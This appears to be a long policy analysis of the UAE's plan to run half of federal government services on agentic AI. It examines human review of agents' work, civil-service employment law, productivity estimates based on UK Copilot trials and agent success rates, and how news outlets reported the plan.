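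Checking a sample takes far fewer people. A few hundred randomly chosen files give almost as good an estimate of an agent's error rate for a million cases as for ten thousand, so an office could take on many more cases without hiring many more checkers. However, a small sample can easily miss a rare but serious mistake, such as an agent wrongly refusing every applicant with an unusual family name.

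When agents hand unusual cases to people, staffing depends on how often that happens and how long those cases take. An office with many unusual family cases or disputed invoices might keep most of its experienced staff. Someone also has to check routine cases now and then, because an agent can be wrong about which cases are routine.

An entity must classify the risks of its own systems, and the amount of review it must do depends partly on that classification. Since the government judges ministers on how fast they adopt AI, they have a reason to classify a service as low-risk. The Cabinet could limit this by setting the risk categories itself, or by requiring a person's approval before any entity refuses a benefit or imposes a fine.

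Review can also be little more than a formality. An official who has to approve 300 files a day cannot read them properly, and after weeks of correct results she may stop trying. A ministry could then say that a person had reviewed every decision, although nobody had checked them properly. For review to work, the official needs enough time, access to the evidence and the power to overrule the agent, all of which cost money.

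### The control tower and the weight of decisions

In October, Omar Al Olama described a different kind of oversight, a federal "control tower" where software and employees audit the records of what agents do. The minister said it reduces the risk that agents stray from their set course, Khalil reported.

This supervisory work employs people. Someone presumably has to decide which warnings deserve attention, find out what caused a strange decision and contact the entity responsible. For example, an auditor might notice that an agent that usually refuses 40 permit applications a night has refused 400. She could stop it, if she has that power, but she would need a colleague who knows the permit rules to find out whether the refusals were wrong. That colleague probably works in the ministry, so the tower could create work there too.

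Al Olama does not appear to have said how many people work on the tower or what jobs they did before. The tower will probably employ far fewer people than the offices whose agents it monitors, since it covers the whole federal government and software does part of the auditing. It also cannot do all the review that the decree-law requires, because an AI system that audits an agent is not a human reviewer. For low-risk services, however, regular audits by employees might be enough.

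Ruba Al Hassan, of Abu Dhabi's government, argues in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier* (2026) that the decisions left to the remaining officials carry more weight, and that institutions must maintain human judgement and accountability to preserve trust.

If she is right, the number of files is a poor guide to how many officials an office needs. An official who used to decide forty applications a day, most of them easy, might now receive only the ten that an agent could not settle, and those ten could fill the whole day. A manager who saw only that the caseload had fallen by three quarters might wrongly conclude that one official could now do the work of four.

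Her argument supports giving reviewers more time, better training and perhaps higher pay. It is less helpful to employees who mainly handled easy cases, because they may not have the experience to take on the hard ones.

### How the personnel law ends a job

The decree-law would not prevent an entity from cutting posts, as long as enough people remained to review its agents and make discretionary decisions. The 2022 personnel law, which took effect on 2 January 2023, governs dismissals and transfers. FAHR's *Human Resources Law in the Federal Government* still presented it as the current law in September 2026. A ministerial council discussed amendments on government human resources in July, so employees should check for changes before relying on any article.

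The personnel law covers civil servants in federal entities, including entities with their own personnel rules. The Cabinet can exempt an entity, but must specify what applies there instead. A nurse and a ministry accountant could therefore have different rights even though both count towards the 80,000.

**Grounds for ending service.** Article 38 lists the reasons an employee's service can end, and the next articles cover who decides, resignation and notice, and the end-of-service payment, according to the contents list in the UAE government's *Federal Decree Law No. (49) of 2022* (2022), the portal's edition of the same law. Other articles mention unexcused absence, illness that lasts longer than the permitted leave, and incompetence or poor performance during probation.

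Those reasons all concern the employee's health, conduct or ability, so they do not fit an employee who does good work but whose tasks have passed to an agent. To end her service, her entity would need a reason in Article 38 that covers reorganisation or abolished posts, or a right to end her contract. Such a reason may exist, because few governments give up the ability to reorganise. She should check Article 38, her contract and the law's executive regulation, the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (48) of 2023* (2023).

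**Restructuring.** The Cabinet approves each federal entity's organisational structure and decides how entities can change it. Each entity also has an annual staff budget that must match the structure. A minister will therefore probably need higher approval to merge three departments into one, but a manager may not need it to leave a single post vacant. The law's rules on structures and staff budgets make no special provision for AI.

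**Notice and compensation.** An employee's contract sets her notice period, which binds both sides. Probation lasts six months and can be extended by another six. To dismiss her during that time, the entity has to give only five working days' notice, but it must show that she is incompetent, unfit for the job or performing poorly. Introducing an AI agent doesn't prove any of these, though a new recruit may find it hard to prove herself if the agent has taken over most of her tasks.

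The law provides for an end-of-service gratuity, and citizens also belong to the state pension scheme. A citizen and a non-citizen who lose identical posts could therefore leave with quite different benefits. The law has separate articles on a grievance committee, a central objections committee and lawsuits, so an employee can challenge a dismissal she thinks was wrong.

**Transfers.** An entity may transfer an employee to another federal entity or to an emirate's government. Her financial entitlements stay the same unless she agrees to the transfer or asked for it. The entity cannot transfer her to a private company unless she requests it. These rules protect her pay better than ministers' general remarks about "higher-value work" do, but the article does not guarantee that her new job will be interesting or that another entity will have a place for her.

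An employee who does badly in AI training also cannot be demoted to a lower grade as a disciplinary penalty. The 2022 law abolished that penalty, according to FAHR's *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning the Federal Decree-Law No. (49) of 2022* (2024). Her entity could still give her a poor appraisal or pass her over for promotion.

### Differences between citizens and foreigners

A federal entity may appoint a foreigner to a vacancy only when no citizen meets the requirements. This rule covers only vacancies, so it does not by itself let an entity remove a foreigner who already has a post. It matters most after a job ends. If agents take over the work of an Emirati accountant and a foreign accountant in the same office, and another entity has one vacancy that suits both, the Emirati gets it.

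The law prohibits discrimination, including by national origin, in both getting and keeping a job. However, government measures to benefit from Emirati staff and make them more competitive do not count as discrimination. A foreign employee would therefore have trouble using this article to challenge a policy of keeping citizens in work first.

Citizens also have a better route into another occupation. The head of an entity may give an Emirati employee paid leave to study for a qualification that the entity needs. A clerk could use this leave to become an accountant or a social worker, which would help her more than a short course on agents. The article on study leave does not offer it to foreigners, and its wording does not require entities to grant it even to citizens.

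Foreign workers' residence permits usually depend on their jobs, so those who lose their posts may have to leave the country if they cannot find another employer. Other employees affected by the same staff cuts could be transferred instead.

### Which reductions would be easiest

The following analysis compares how easy the law would make each way of reducing staff and how likely outsiders would be to notice it. It does not describe reported policy.

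The easiest way to end a post would be to leave it empty. The entity can cancel vacancies or decline to replace people who leave. Nobody loses a job, so it needs no ground for dismissal and gives no notice. An applicant may never learn that the post she wanted no longer exists, and she probably has no right to use a grievance committee for employees.

Outsiders would struggle to see this kind of reduction because FAHR does not publish a current headcount. The reduction would also be hard to attribute to AI. A ministry might stop hiring because agents do the work, because it has less money or because it could never find qualified candidates.

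The government could end work by outside suppliers almost as easily, depending on their contracts. A call-centre company that does government work must follow the decree-law on AI, but the personnel law does not protect its employees.

An entity can also easily reduce its temporary staff by waiting for their work to end, because under the personnel law temporary work lasts for a set period or until a particular job is complete. Employees on the law's flexible pattern have hours that may vary with the amount of work, so they could keep their posts but lose hours and possibly pay, which a headcount would not show.

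Transfers would be lawful and attract fairly little attention, but they save money only if the receiving entity has a real vacancy. An employee who moved to an emirate's government would leave the federal headcount but still work for the state, so a drop in that headcount could overstate how many people had lost government jobs.

The government could also encourage people to leave early. An offer of early retirement would mainly suit older Emiratis, since citizens belong to the state pension scheme. It would be more open than a hiring freeze, because staff would have to be told about it. It might also be expensive, and an entity could lose the experienced caseworkers it needs to review its agents.

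Abolishing filled posts would be the hardest and most visible way to cut jobs. An entity might need Cabinet approval for a new structure, and it would need a lawful reason to end each employee's service. It would also have to give notice, pay what it owed and perhaps defend its decisions before a committee or a court. If the employees were citizens, the cuts would conflict with Emiratisation policy, and members of the Federal National Council would probably object. A government that wanted a smaller workforce would therefore have good reason to try the quieter methods first, and the number of jobs could fall without any mass dismissals.

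## What measured results say about a tenfold gain

The official aim is to give 80,000 employees the productive capacity of 800,000, a tenfold gain. No trial in a government office has measured anything close to that. British civil servants who tried AI assistants in late 2024 mostly reported saving about half an hour a day, a gain of less than 10 per cent. Today's agents can do much more than those assistants could, but a search found no government trials of agents in casework.

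### How much work agents would have to take over

Suppose agents take over a share *s* of the hours that staff now work, and staff then spend a fraction *r* of those hours reviewing what the agents did. The same work now needs only 1 − s + s·r of the old staff time, so output per employee rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s + s·r)

If agents do work that now takes up half of staff time (s = 0.5) and nobody reviews it, output per employee doubles. If review takes a fifth of the time saved (r = 0.2), the gain is about 1.7-fold. A tenfold gain requires agents to do work that takes up 90 per cent of staff time, with no review. With r = 0.2, the gain at 90 per cent is about 3.6-fold.

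Review time also limits the gain. At *r* = 0.2, agents that took over every government task would raise output only fivefold, because staff would still spend a fifth of their old hours checking. For a tenfold gain, review can take at most a tenth of the time saved, however good the agents are. The decree-law on AI requires human review, so *r* can't be zero in federal entities, though it could be small where officials check only a sample.

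The 50% target does not tell us what *s* will be, because it counts sectors, services and operations, not hours of work.

The mix of jobs matters even more. Suppose half of the 80,000 work in offices where agents take over 90 per cent of the work, and the other half teach, nurse or inspect buildings, where agents take over 10 per cent. With no review, the offices would achieve a tenfold gain, but the workforce as a whole would achieve only a twofold one.

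The gain of more than 40 per cent that Al Gergawi cited for some sectors is much easier to reach. Agents would have to take over about 29 per cent of staff time if staff did not review their work, or 36 per cent with r = 0.2.

### What each gain would mean for headcount

The table starts from 80,000 employees and rounds to the nearest thousand. These are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Gain in output per employee | Staff needed for today's output | Staff needed for 50 per cent more output | Staff needed for twice the output |
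|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 57,000 | 86,000 | 114,000 |
| 1.7 (s = 0.5, r = 0.2) | 48,000 | 72,000 | 96,000 |
| 2 (s = 0.5, no review) | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| 3.6 (s = 0.9, r = 0.2) | 22,000 | 34,000 | 45,000 |
| 10 (s = 0.9, no review) | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |

Growth in demand could easily keep everyone employed after a modest productivity gain, but after a tenfold gain the government would have to find ten times as much useful work to keep 80,000 people busy. It could do many more tax audits, but the number of birth certificates it issues depends on the number of births.

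### Where the formula breaks down

The formula holds only if staff spend every freed hour on more of the same work. They may use the time for something else, or for nothing in particular. The formula also leaves out delays elsewhere. If an application waits three weeks for a medical report, a faster clerk will not complete more applications until the reports come faster too.

Small time savings are hard to turn into whole posts. If each employee saves 26 minutes a day, it takes about 17 of them to free one full working day. A team of five saves a little over two hours a day, which is useful but much less than a full-time job.

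The formula can also understate the gain, because agents may do work that no one did before. If an audit office checks one payment in twenty by hand and an agent starts checking the other nineteen, the office checks twenty times as many payments as before. But the formula gives no gain, because the agent has taken over none of the staff's hours. Whether this is a twentyfold gain depends on what the extra checks find, which may be very little if the auditors were already picking the most suspicious payments.

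A government could also report a tenfold rise in capacity, without getting ten times as much useful work done, by counting the hours that agents run. OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday by September. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures running time, not researchers' productivity. By that measure, 80,000 federal employees, each with nine agents running a full day, would count as 800,000 workers, whatever the agents produced. Officials haven't proposed this measure, but they don't seem to have defined "productive capacity" either.

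### ADNOC's figures

ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, has the most published numbers of any UAE organisation. In May its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, said it had more than 115 agents in functions such as HR, finance, procurement and auditing, according to the official account, *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026). ADNOC had trained 20,000 employees to build agentic models for their own jobs, and 3,000 of those models were active. Use of agentic AI had reached 80 per cent over the previous 90 days, though it is unclear from the account who the 80 per cent are.

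All of these figures measure training or use. They show that ADNOC's staff have adopted the tools, but the users counted could include both an employee who opens an agent once a week to tidy up a report and one whose agent does half her job. There is roughly one active model for every seven trained employees, so either colleagues share models or most trainees do not have one running.

ADNOC has also published one estimate of the time AI saves. According to The National (2025), by November 2025 it had trained more than 40,000 employees in AI, use was above 90 per cent, and the company was saving over 70,000 hours a month. That is about 1.75 hours a month for each trained employee, or roughly 1 per cent of working time, which is a gain of 1.01 in the formula. The estimate covers the two years after ADNOC gave its staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so it predates the figures from May, and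 newer agents may well save more.

A better result comes from the company's plants. Al Jaber said that more than 200 uses of AI were helping to halve unplanned shutdowns, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s Adnoc Uses AI to Reduce Unplanned Shutdowns by Half* (2025). This is a real measure of output, since a plant that keeps running produces more, but it is a poor guide to a permit office, which has no machinery to keep running. It also doesn't measure how many people ADNOC needs.

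### Abu Dhabi's automation programme

Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) reported that by September 2025 the emirate's government had put more than 100 uses of AI into service across over 40 entities, and that over 95 per cent of its 30,000-plus employees had completed AI training. The government's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 has a budget of 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion), or more than 400,000 dirhams per employee, though the money also pays for things like cloud computing and security that the government might have bought anyway.

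The best-known part of the programme is AutoGov, a feature of the emirate's TAMM app. It renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments once a resident consents, according to Rashid (2026) in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* reports that nearly everyone in the emirate uses the app.

This looks like a real improvement for residents, but it is much less clear that it frees officials' time. If a driver could already renew a car registration on a phone, and software approved it, AutoGov saves the driver a few minutes and the licensing office almost no time. Offices where residents used to turn up in person with mistakes in their forms would benefit more.

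The emirate also uses AI to flag patients at risk of diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Catching these conditions early could prevent expensive complications, but Rashid notes that nobody yet knows how much money the AI has saved or how many hospital visits it has prevented.

None of these accounts includes the number of cases per employee or posts before and after automation. A useful measure would link staffing and spending to a service's results. According to Ata, Dubai's new productivity system is meant to do this.

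### The British trials of AI assistants

The British government has published the most detailed trials, though the tools they tested are now old. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, it gave 20,000 employees of 12 public organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The 7,115 who answered a survey estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). More than a third reported saving over half an hour, and 17 per cent noticed no clear saving.

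The report converts 26 minutes a day into 13 days a year, which is correct for about 225 working days of seven and a half hours. The 26 minutes is the weak point because participants chose from ranges such as "more than an hour", and the analysts used the middle of each range, with a maximum of 60 minutes. Nobody timed the work or compared the users with colleagues who had no licence.

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, ran its own evaluation over the same three months. It had 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent of which went to volunteers, and 300 people returned usable diaries of a week's tasks. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) puts the average saving at 1.3 hours for drafting a document, 0.7 hours for summarising a meeting and 0.2 hours for writing an email. Scheduling took 0.6 hours longer with Copilot.

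The analysts calculated these averages more carefully than most. They counted time as a loss if a person threw away what Copilot produced or did a task only because she had Copilot. This cut the apparent saving on editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4.

The department does not give a daily total. Multiplying the saving for each kind of task by the number of times people reported it gives a rough estimate of a little over 600 hours for the 300 diaries, or about 25 minutes per person per working day. That is close to the cross-government figure, but the two results are not independent, since the department's staff probably took part in both.

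The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others, and more accurately. In Excel they took about four and a half minutes longer and made more mistakes, although people had reported in the diaries that they saved time on data analysis. Eleven people are far too few to settle anything, but the disagreement is a good reason not to rely heavily on users' own estimates of the time they saved.

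Productivity matters most for jobs, and the department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised it. It had collected little data on this, so the finding is weak. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. Some users said they spent the time on policy and strategy, and others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunch.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who did not have it. It covers October 2024 to March 2025 and estimates that users saved 19 minutes a day, after adjusting for differences such as grade, job and interest in AI. The trial was not randomised, relied on what staff reported, and left out frontline staff such as those in job centres.

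The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret. The same analysis gives savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on email, so 19 looks more like an average per task, across eight tasks, than a daily total. But saving 19 minutes on each of eight tasks would add up to over two and a half hours, and only 30 per cent of users thought they saved at least an hour. The users' own estimates average about 37 minutes a day when scored in the same way as the cross-government survey.

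Of those who described how they used the time they saved, 89 per cent spent it on other work. That fits what UAE officials have said about higher-value tasks. A few users found that checking Copilot's output took up all the time it had saved, so for them *r* in the formula is 1.

Software developers reported the largest savings. More than 1,000 of them in 50 departments tested AI coding assistants between November 2024 and February 2025 (Government Transformation's *Government coders save 28 days a year with AI tools*). They estimated that they saved 56 minutes a day, though optimism might have inflated this figure, according to the trial's report (Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*).

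The next table converts these savings into gains, using a working day of seven and a half hours. The last column shows the time the same saving would free in a workforce of 80,000, expressed as a number of full-time employees. It assumes that every worker could save as much as the participants did, which is optimistic because so many are teachers and nurses.

| Trial | Minutes saved a day | Gain in output per employee | Equivalent in a workforce of 80,000 |
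|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 26 | 1.06 | 4,600 |
| Department for Business and Trade | about 25 | 1.06 | 4,400 |
| Department for Work and Pensions (users' estimates) | about 37 | 1.09 | 6,600 |
| Coding assistants | 56 | 1.14 | 10,000 |

The trials are better evidence about how people work with AI than about how much the UAE can achieve. They show that staff keep checking the AI's work, that savings vary a lot by task, and that spare time does not automatically become output. The numbers don't set a limit on the UAE's gains, because participants used assistants rather than agents and AI models have improved enormously in the two years since.

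### How often current agents finish real work

The best recent measurements come from organisations that do research. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its own agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

The agents' success depended heavily on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that they managed 79 per cent of the checks on training runs, the long computing jobs that produce new models, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

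The formula should also include failures, because somebody has to redo the failed work. Suppose checking each result takes a fifth of the time the task used to take, and a person redoes every failed task from scratch. With 46 per cent success, staff still need 74 per cent of the old time, a gain of about 1.35 times on those tasks. With 79 per cent success the gain is 2.4 times, and with 25 per cent it is 1.05 times. This estimate is a little pessimistic, since a failed attempt often contains something useful.

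For a tenfold gain, staff could spend no more than a tenth of the old time checking and redoing the agents' work. Across everything the workforce does, agents would need to succeed about 95 times in 100, and staff would need to check each result in a twentieth of the time it once took to produce.

The formula also leaves out the cost of the agents. Udinmwen reported that some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. Processing a routine permit should cost a tiny fraction of that, but a ministry that wants to lower its operating costs still has to subtract what it spends on agents from what it saves on staff.

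Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of those two, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

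An agent that scores 65 per cent may save less than 65 per cent of an official's time. If it completes most of a housing file but leaves out one income check, an official has to find the omission, which may mean going through the whole file.

These numbers will probably be out of date well before April 2028. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

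### Why casework could turn out better or worse

Research tasks are a poor stand-in for government casework, but there is little other evidence. Even some new tests of valuable work leave government out. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design. They excluded government because they wanted to cover the fields where the most advanced models will matter most.

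Casework should be easier for agents than research in some ways. A researcher's task is often new, while a licensing office handles the same application thousands of times under written rules, so fixing a common mistake can prevent it in later cases. Many cases also take a person twenty minutes rather than three hours, which gives an agent fewer chances to go wrong. An agent seems very likely to succeed on well over 46 per cent of simple renewals with complete records.

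Casework is also harder for other reasons. A programmer can often run code to see whether it works, but an official can't run a test to find out whether they were right to believe an applicant's explanation. Applicants leave out documents, spell their names in different ways and sometimes lie. The records an agent needs may be spread across several entities' systems. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over and know enough to spot a bad result, while a new clerk may do neither.

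An agent's mistakes would also harm mostly applicants rather than the ministry. If an agent gets 1 per cent of 500,000 applications wrong, 5,000 applicants receive the wrong answer. Once someone has found those cases, correcting them at an hour each would take about three officials working for a year, so the errors would barely lower the ministry's productivity figures.

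## How news outlets reported the plan

The Romanian newspaper Adevărul and Overclockers, a Russian-language technology site, reportedly presented the plan as AI replacing state employees. Searches found neither article, so it is unclear how they worded the claim or whether they gave any evidence for it. In the coverage they did find, headlines often referred to half of the government rather than half of government services, and only one outlet, an anonymous and sarcastic news feed, described the plan as the end of people's jobs.

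### What outlets reported about staff

Most outlets reported that the government will train its staff. The AI news site The Decoder reported this in *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents*, as did the Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times in *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026). The Belarusian site Charter97 also reported it, under a much more alarming headline, *UAE Head Announces Handing Over The Country's Governance To AI* (2026).

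Some outlets described the training as compulsory. Computer Weekly referred to its "mandatory nature", and the Canadian site The Deep Dive wrote in *UAE Announces Plan to Run Half Its Government on AI* that employees are "required to complete" it. In the official April text, the government promises to "support" employees in learning the tools, which sounds more like an offer than a requirement. But the Prime Minister wrote on X that every employee "will be trained", so the stricter reading is reasonable.

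Two publications stressed that people would stay involved. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National wrote in an editorial, *The UAE is on a journey to see what Agentic AI can do* (2026), that humans "will remain at the heart of public service". *Human centric AI inside the UAE's strategy for safe government automation* (2026), an article in the Indian magazine The Week, describes an emphasis on keeping humans "at the centre".

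Some outlets also took a very positive view of the promised training. The headline of *UAE launches bold AI transformation* (2026), in the Lebanese newspaper Annahar, continues "Every government employee to become an AI expert". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East took the training as a sign of "hybrid human-machine governance".

The exception is TokenFeed's *The UAE is hiring. The employees don't sleep*. Its anonymous author joked that the phrase "executive partner" sounded like a job description and was therefore, "in a sense, a termination notice". The joke is about the Prime Minister's choice of words, not an actual job loss.

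The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. An AI system wrote the monitor's entry on the plan, OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), which says the UAE plans to "automate 50% of its federal operations". The entry classes the plan as a hazard, meaning it could cause harm but has not done so. It lists mismanagement, rights violations and disruption as possible harms, but not job losses. The OECD tells readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

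| Outlet | What the headline covers | What it reported about staff | Source for the point about staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Half of the government | All will be trained | The Prime Minister's post on X |
| Computer Weekly | Half of government operations | All will be trained, and must be | The government's announcement |
| Khaleej Times | Half of government services | All will be trained | The post on X and the official text |
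| The National (editorial) | No figure | 80,000 will be trained, and humans will remain | An announcement for the training, none for the rest |
| The Week | "Safe government automation" | Humans stay at the centre | None named where the claim appears |
| Charter97 | The country's governance | All will be trained | Gulf News |
| OECD | "Massive government automation" | Nothing | None |
| TokenFeed | "Employees" that don't sleep | Staff will be trained, but the plan is a kind of dismissal | None for the dismissal, which is the author's joke |

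### Two official versions of the announcement

The government put out two English versions of the announcement on 23 April. Dubai Media Office wrote that the framework is "aiming to transform" half of sectors and services. The Prime Minister wrote on X that half of sectors, services and operations "will run on Agentic AI" and that AI "is no longer a tool". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the post in *From the UAE* (2026).

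Editors who wrote that AI would "run" half the government were using the verb from the Prime Minister's post on X. The post is shorter, bolder and easier to quote than the Cabinet text. The Decoder named X as its source, and Khaleej Times and Computer Weekly both quoted the line about AI no longer being a tool.

The UAE Government portal describes the plan more mildly, as a framework that "mandates the use of Agentic AI in" half of sectors, services and operations. Officials can still do much of the work in a service that uses an agent, but this seems less likely if the service runs on agents or the government has automated it.

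### How half of services can become half of employees

None of the articles found reports that half of federal employees will lose their jobs. But a reader, or an editor in a hurry, could get there in four steps:

1. Half of "sectors, services and operations" becomes half of services. Al Amir, in *UAE to move 50% of government services to AI within two years*, a Gulf News article, kept all three units in the opening sentence, but the headline has only services. This is ordinary shortening, though it leaves out internal work such as payroll and purchasing.
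2. Half of services becomes half of the government. A UAE outlet did this on the first day, in Sharjah 24's *UAE to deploy Agentic AI across 50% of government within 2 years* (2026), which credits the state news agency. The official text gives this step some support, because its own headline promises agents across half of government "sectors", the broadest of the three units.
3. Half of the government becomes half of governing. The Uzbek site Darakchi did this in Darakchi's *Half of public administration in the UAE will be transferred*, although the article itself gives the target as half of services. Charter97's headline goes further and hands over the whole country's governance. The official text calls AI a partner that supports decisions, so it does not support a transfer of power on this scale.
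4. Half of public administration becomes half of the people who work in it. The official text does not support this step at all. It has no percentage for staff, and it promises to train every employee.

The fourth step is easy to take because "administration" can mean either the work or the people who do it. Suppose a ministry has ten services and 100 employees, with ten employees handling the five simplest services and ninety handling the other five. If agents took over the five simplest, half of the services would be converted and the work of ten people would change. If agents took over the other five, half would still be converted, but the work of ninety people would change. The share of services converted would not show how many people the ministry then dismissed, moved or kept on to review the agents.

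Charter97, a Belarusian outlet, named Gulf News in Dubai as its source. The Gulf News headline referred to half of services, but Charter97's referred to the country's governance. In the article itself, Charter97 still wrote "up to 50%" of services and operations.

Translation may have contributed. Charter97's English article has the line "For two years" under its headline, which suggests that AI would govern the UAE for only two years. This could easily be a hasty translation of the Russian *за два года*, which means "within two years". The Russian word *управление* is also ambiguous, since it can mean management, administration or government. Darakchi's text is so similar to Charter97's that both probably come from the same Russian-language report.

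Some headlines got other details wrong. The Indian site NewKerala's page title for *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* gives the deadline as 2026, two years early. BeInCrypto wrote in a headline, listed by the OECD monitor, that AI agents will run Dubai, but the federal plan does not cover Dubai's government. Circuit's headline is *Abu Dhabi's Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government*, but the article reports that the company "plans to start" doing so.

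### The case for expecting replacement

The official April text gave journalists good grounds to expect job losses. The plan is for "autonomous execution and decision-making", and many officials are employed to carry out procedures and make decisions. It also aims to reduce operating costs, and salaries are a large part of those costs in most offices. The Prime Minister said the government was "proud of all its employees" and wanted to "fully engage them", but he did not promise that they would keep their posts.

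The official aim of cutting costs is probably the strongest of these grounds, but many readers never saw it. It does not appear in the post on X as Khaleej Times and Marginal Revolution quoted it. Nor is it in the articles in The Decoder, Computer Weekly, Khaleej Times and Charter97, or in The National's editorial. Charter97 ran the most alarming headline of these without mentioning the aim that would best have supported a story about jobs.

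These grounds justify asking how many people the government will need, but reporting that AI is replacing state employees would require evidence that the government has cut posts or plans to. The missing guarantee is the weakest of the three grounds, because governments seldom promise to keep every post when they introduce new technology. An accurate headline might have been that the UAE wants AI agents to handle half of its government services and has not said how many staff it will need afterwards.

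### Criticism about accountability

The most detailed criticism found for this report is about the people who use government services, not the civil servants who provide them. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, called the plan "reckless" in a Project Syndicate commentary, which Taipei Times (2026) printed on 7 May.

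They based their argument on three earlier failures. In the Netherlands, a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for supposedly unlawful debts. Arkansas and Idaho used algorithms to assess how much home care disabled people needed, and the algorithms cut some people's care by 20 to 50 per cent.

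The commentary drew three risks from these cases. An agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases before anyone notices. When an agent takes many steps in sequence, nobody may be able to work out afterwards which one went wrong. And people who receive a wrong decision have to prove their innocence, which is hardest for those with little money, time or command of the language. Its example of a migrant worker whose residence renewal fails because the software cannot read his employer's documents fits the UAE well, given how many foreigners live there.

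A reader could easily mistake this for an argument about jobs. In their American example, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh wrote that the two states "replaced nurses with algorithms", meaning that algorithms took over assessing patients' needs. They do not say in the commentary whether any nurses lost their jobs. When they recommended "augmenting, rather than replacing", they were referring to human decision-making.

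The commentary also overstated the official position. It said AI is supposed to act as the government's partner "without human intervention", but the Prime Minister used that phrase only for what AI models can do today. The commentary came out seven months before the decree-law on AI in federal entities, which answers some of its concerns on paper by requiring human review and preserving existing rights to appeal. The commentary's objection to judging ministries by how quickly they adopt AI still stands.

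Repeated translation introduced errors into *Watch out for AI government*, an article on the English version of the Moldovan site Logos Press. It calls the second author "Emilia Stoymenova Spirit", because *duh* means "spirit" in Slovene, and its dateline reads "Loveland", apparently for Ljubljana, where she teaches. It also moves the announcement to early April. The argument is intact, but these mistakes are a good reason not to rely on second-hand accounts of what Adevărul and Overclockers published.

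### Coverage inside the UAE

Newspapers in the UAE were often more precise about the 50% target than foreign ones, partly because they copied the official text. After quoting the Prime Minister's post, Khaleej Times ran several paragraphs that match the Cabinet's text almost word for word, without marking them as quotations. The Abu Dhabi paper The National added praise of its own in its 23 April news report, *UAE to launch new AI powered government model within two years* (2026), describing the government as "at the forefront of global efforts" to use AI responsibly.

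The number of outlets carrying a story can therefore be misleading. In June, Aletihad credited the state news agency for its report on Al Gergawi's speech to 600 government employees. Emarat Al Youm's Arabic report opens in nearly the same way but carries the newspaper's own byline. A reader who saw both might think two newspapers had sent reporters.

Foreign outlets also carry the UAE state agency's text. In August the Indian agency ANI distributed a report on the National Committee's workshop, and Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) credits the report to both ANI and the state agency. NewKerala's copy lists ANI as the author, so readers could easily mistake it for independent Indian reporting.

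UAE coverage includes outside experts, but many of them work for companies that could gain from the plan. *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services*, by Hetarth on a marketing software company's website, reports that AI experts "have welcomed" the plan. One works for ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work. The article focuses on what the plan means for residents, who will have fewer forms to fill in. Officials who now process those forms might have described the plan differently.

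None of the articles in Khaleej Times, The Decoder, Computer Weekly and Charter97 quotes an ordinary federal employee about their own job, nor does The National's editorial. Foreign and domestic outlets share this failing equally. Six hundred employees attended the June event, but the state agency's report led with what the minister told them.

No union or staff association appears in those articles either. The UAE does not allow independent trade unions, and public employees may not strike. In many countries a union would respond to an announcement like this within hours, and journalists could quote it on how many jobs were at risk. Federal employees can file grievances under the personnel law, but that process handles individual complaints and does not give the workforce a spokesperson.

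Press conditions and media ownership in the UAE make independent criticism of the plan less likely. The Decoder warned that AI decisions would face little oversight in a country "with limited press freedom". Langlois's *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE, Human Rights Fall* criticised AI programmes more broadly in what he called the Gulf's "modern police states", but it was about President Trump's 2025 visit and predates the plan. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who now oversees the agentic AI plan, owned The National's publisher, IMI, when it backed a bid for Britain's Telegraph newspaper in 2023.

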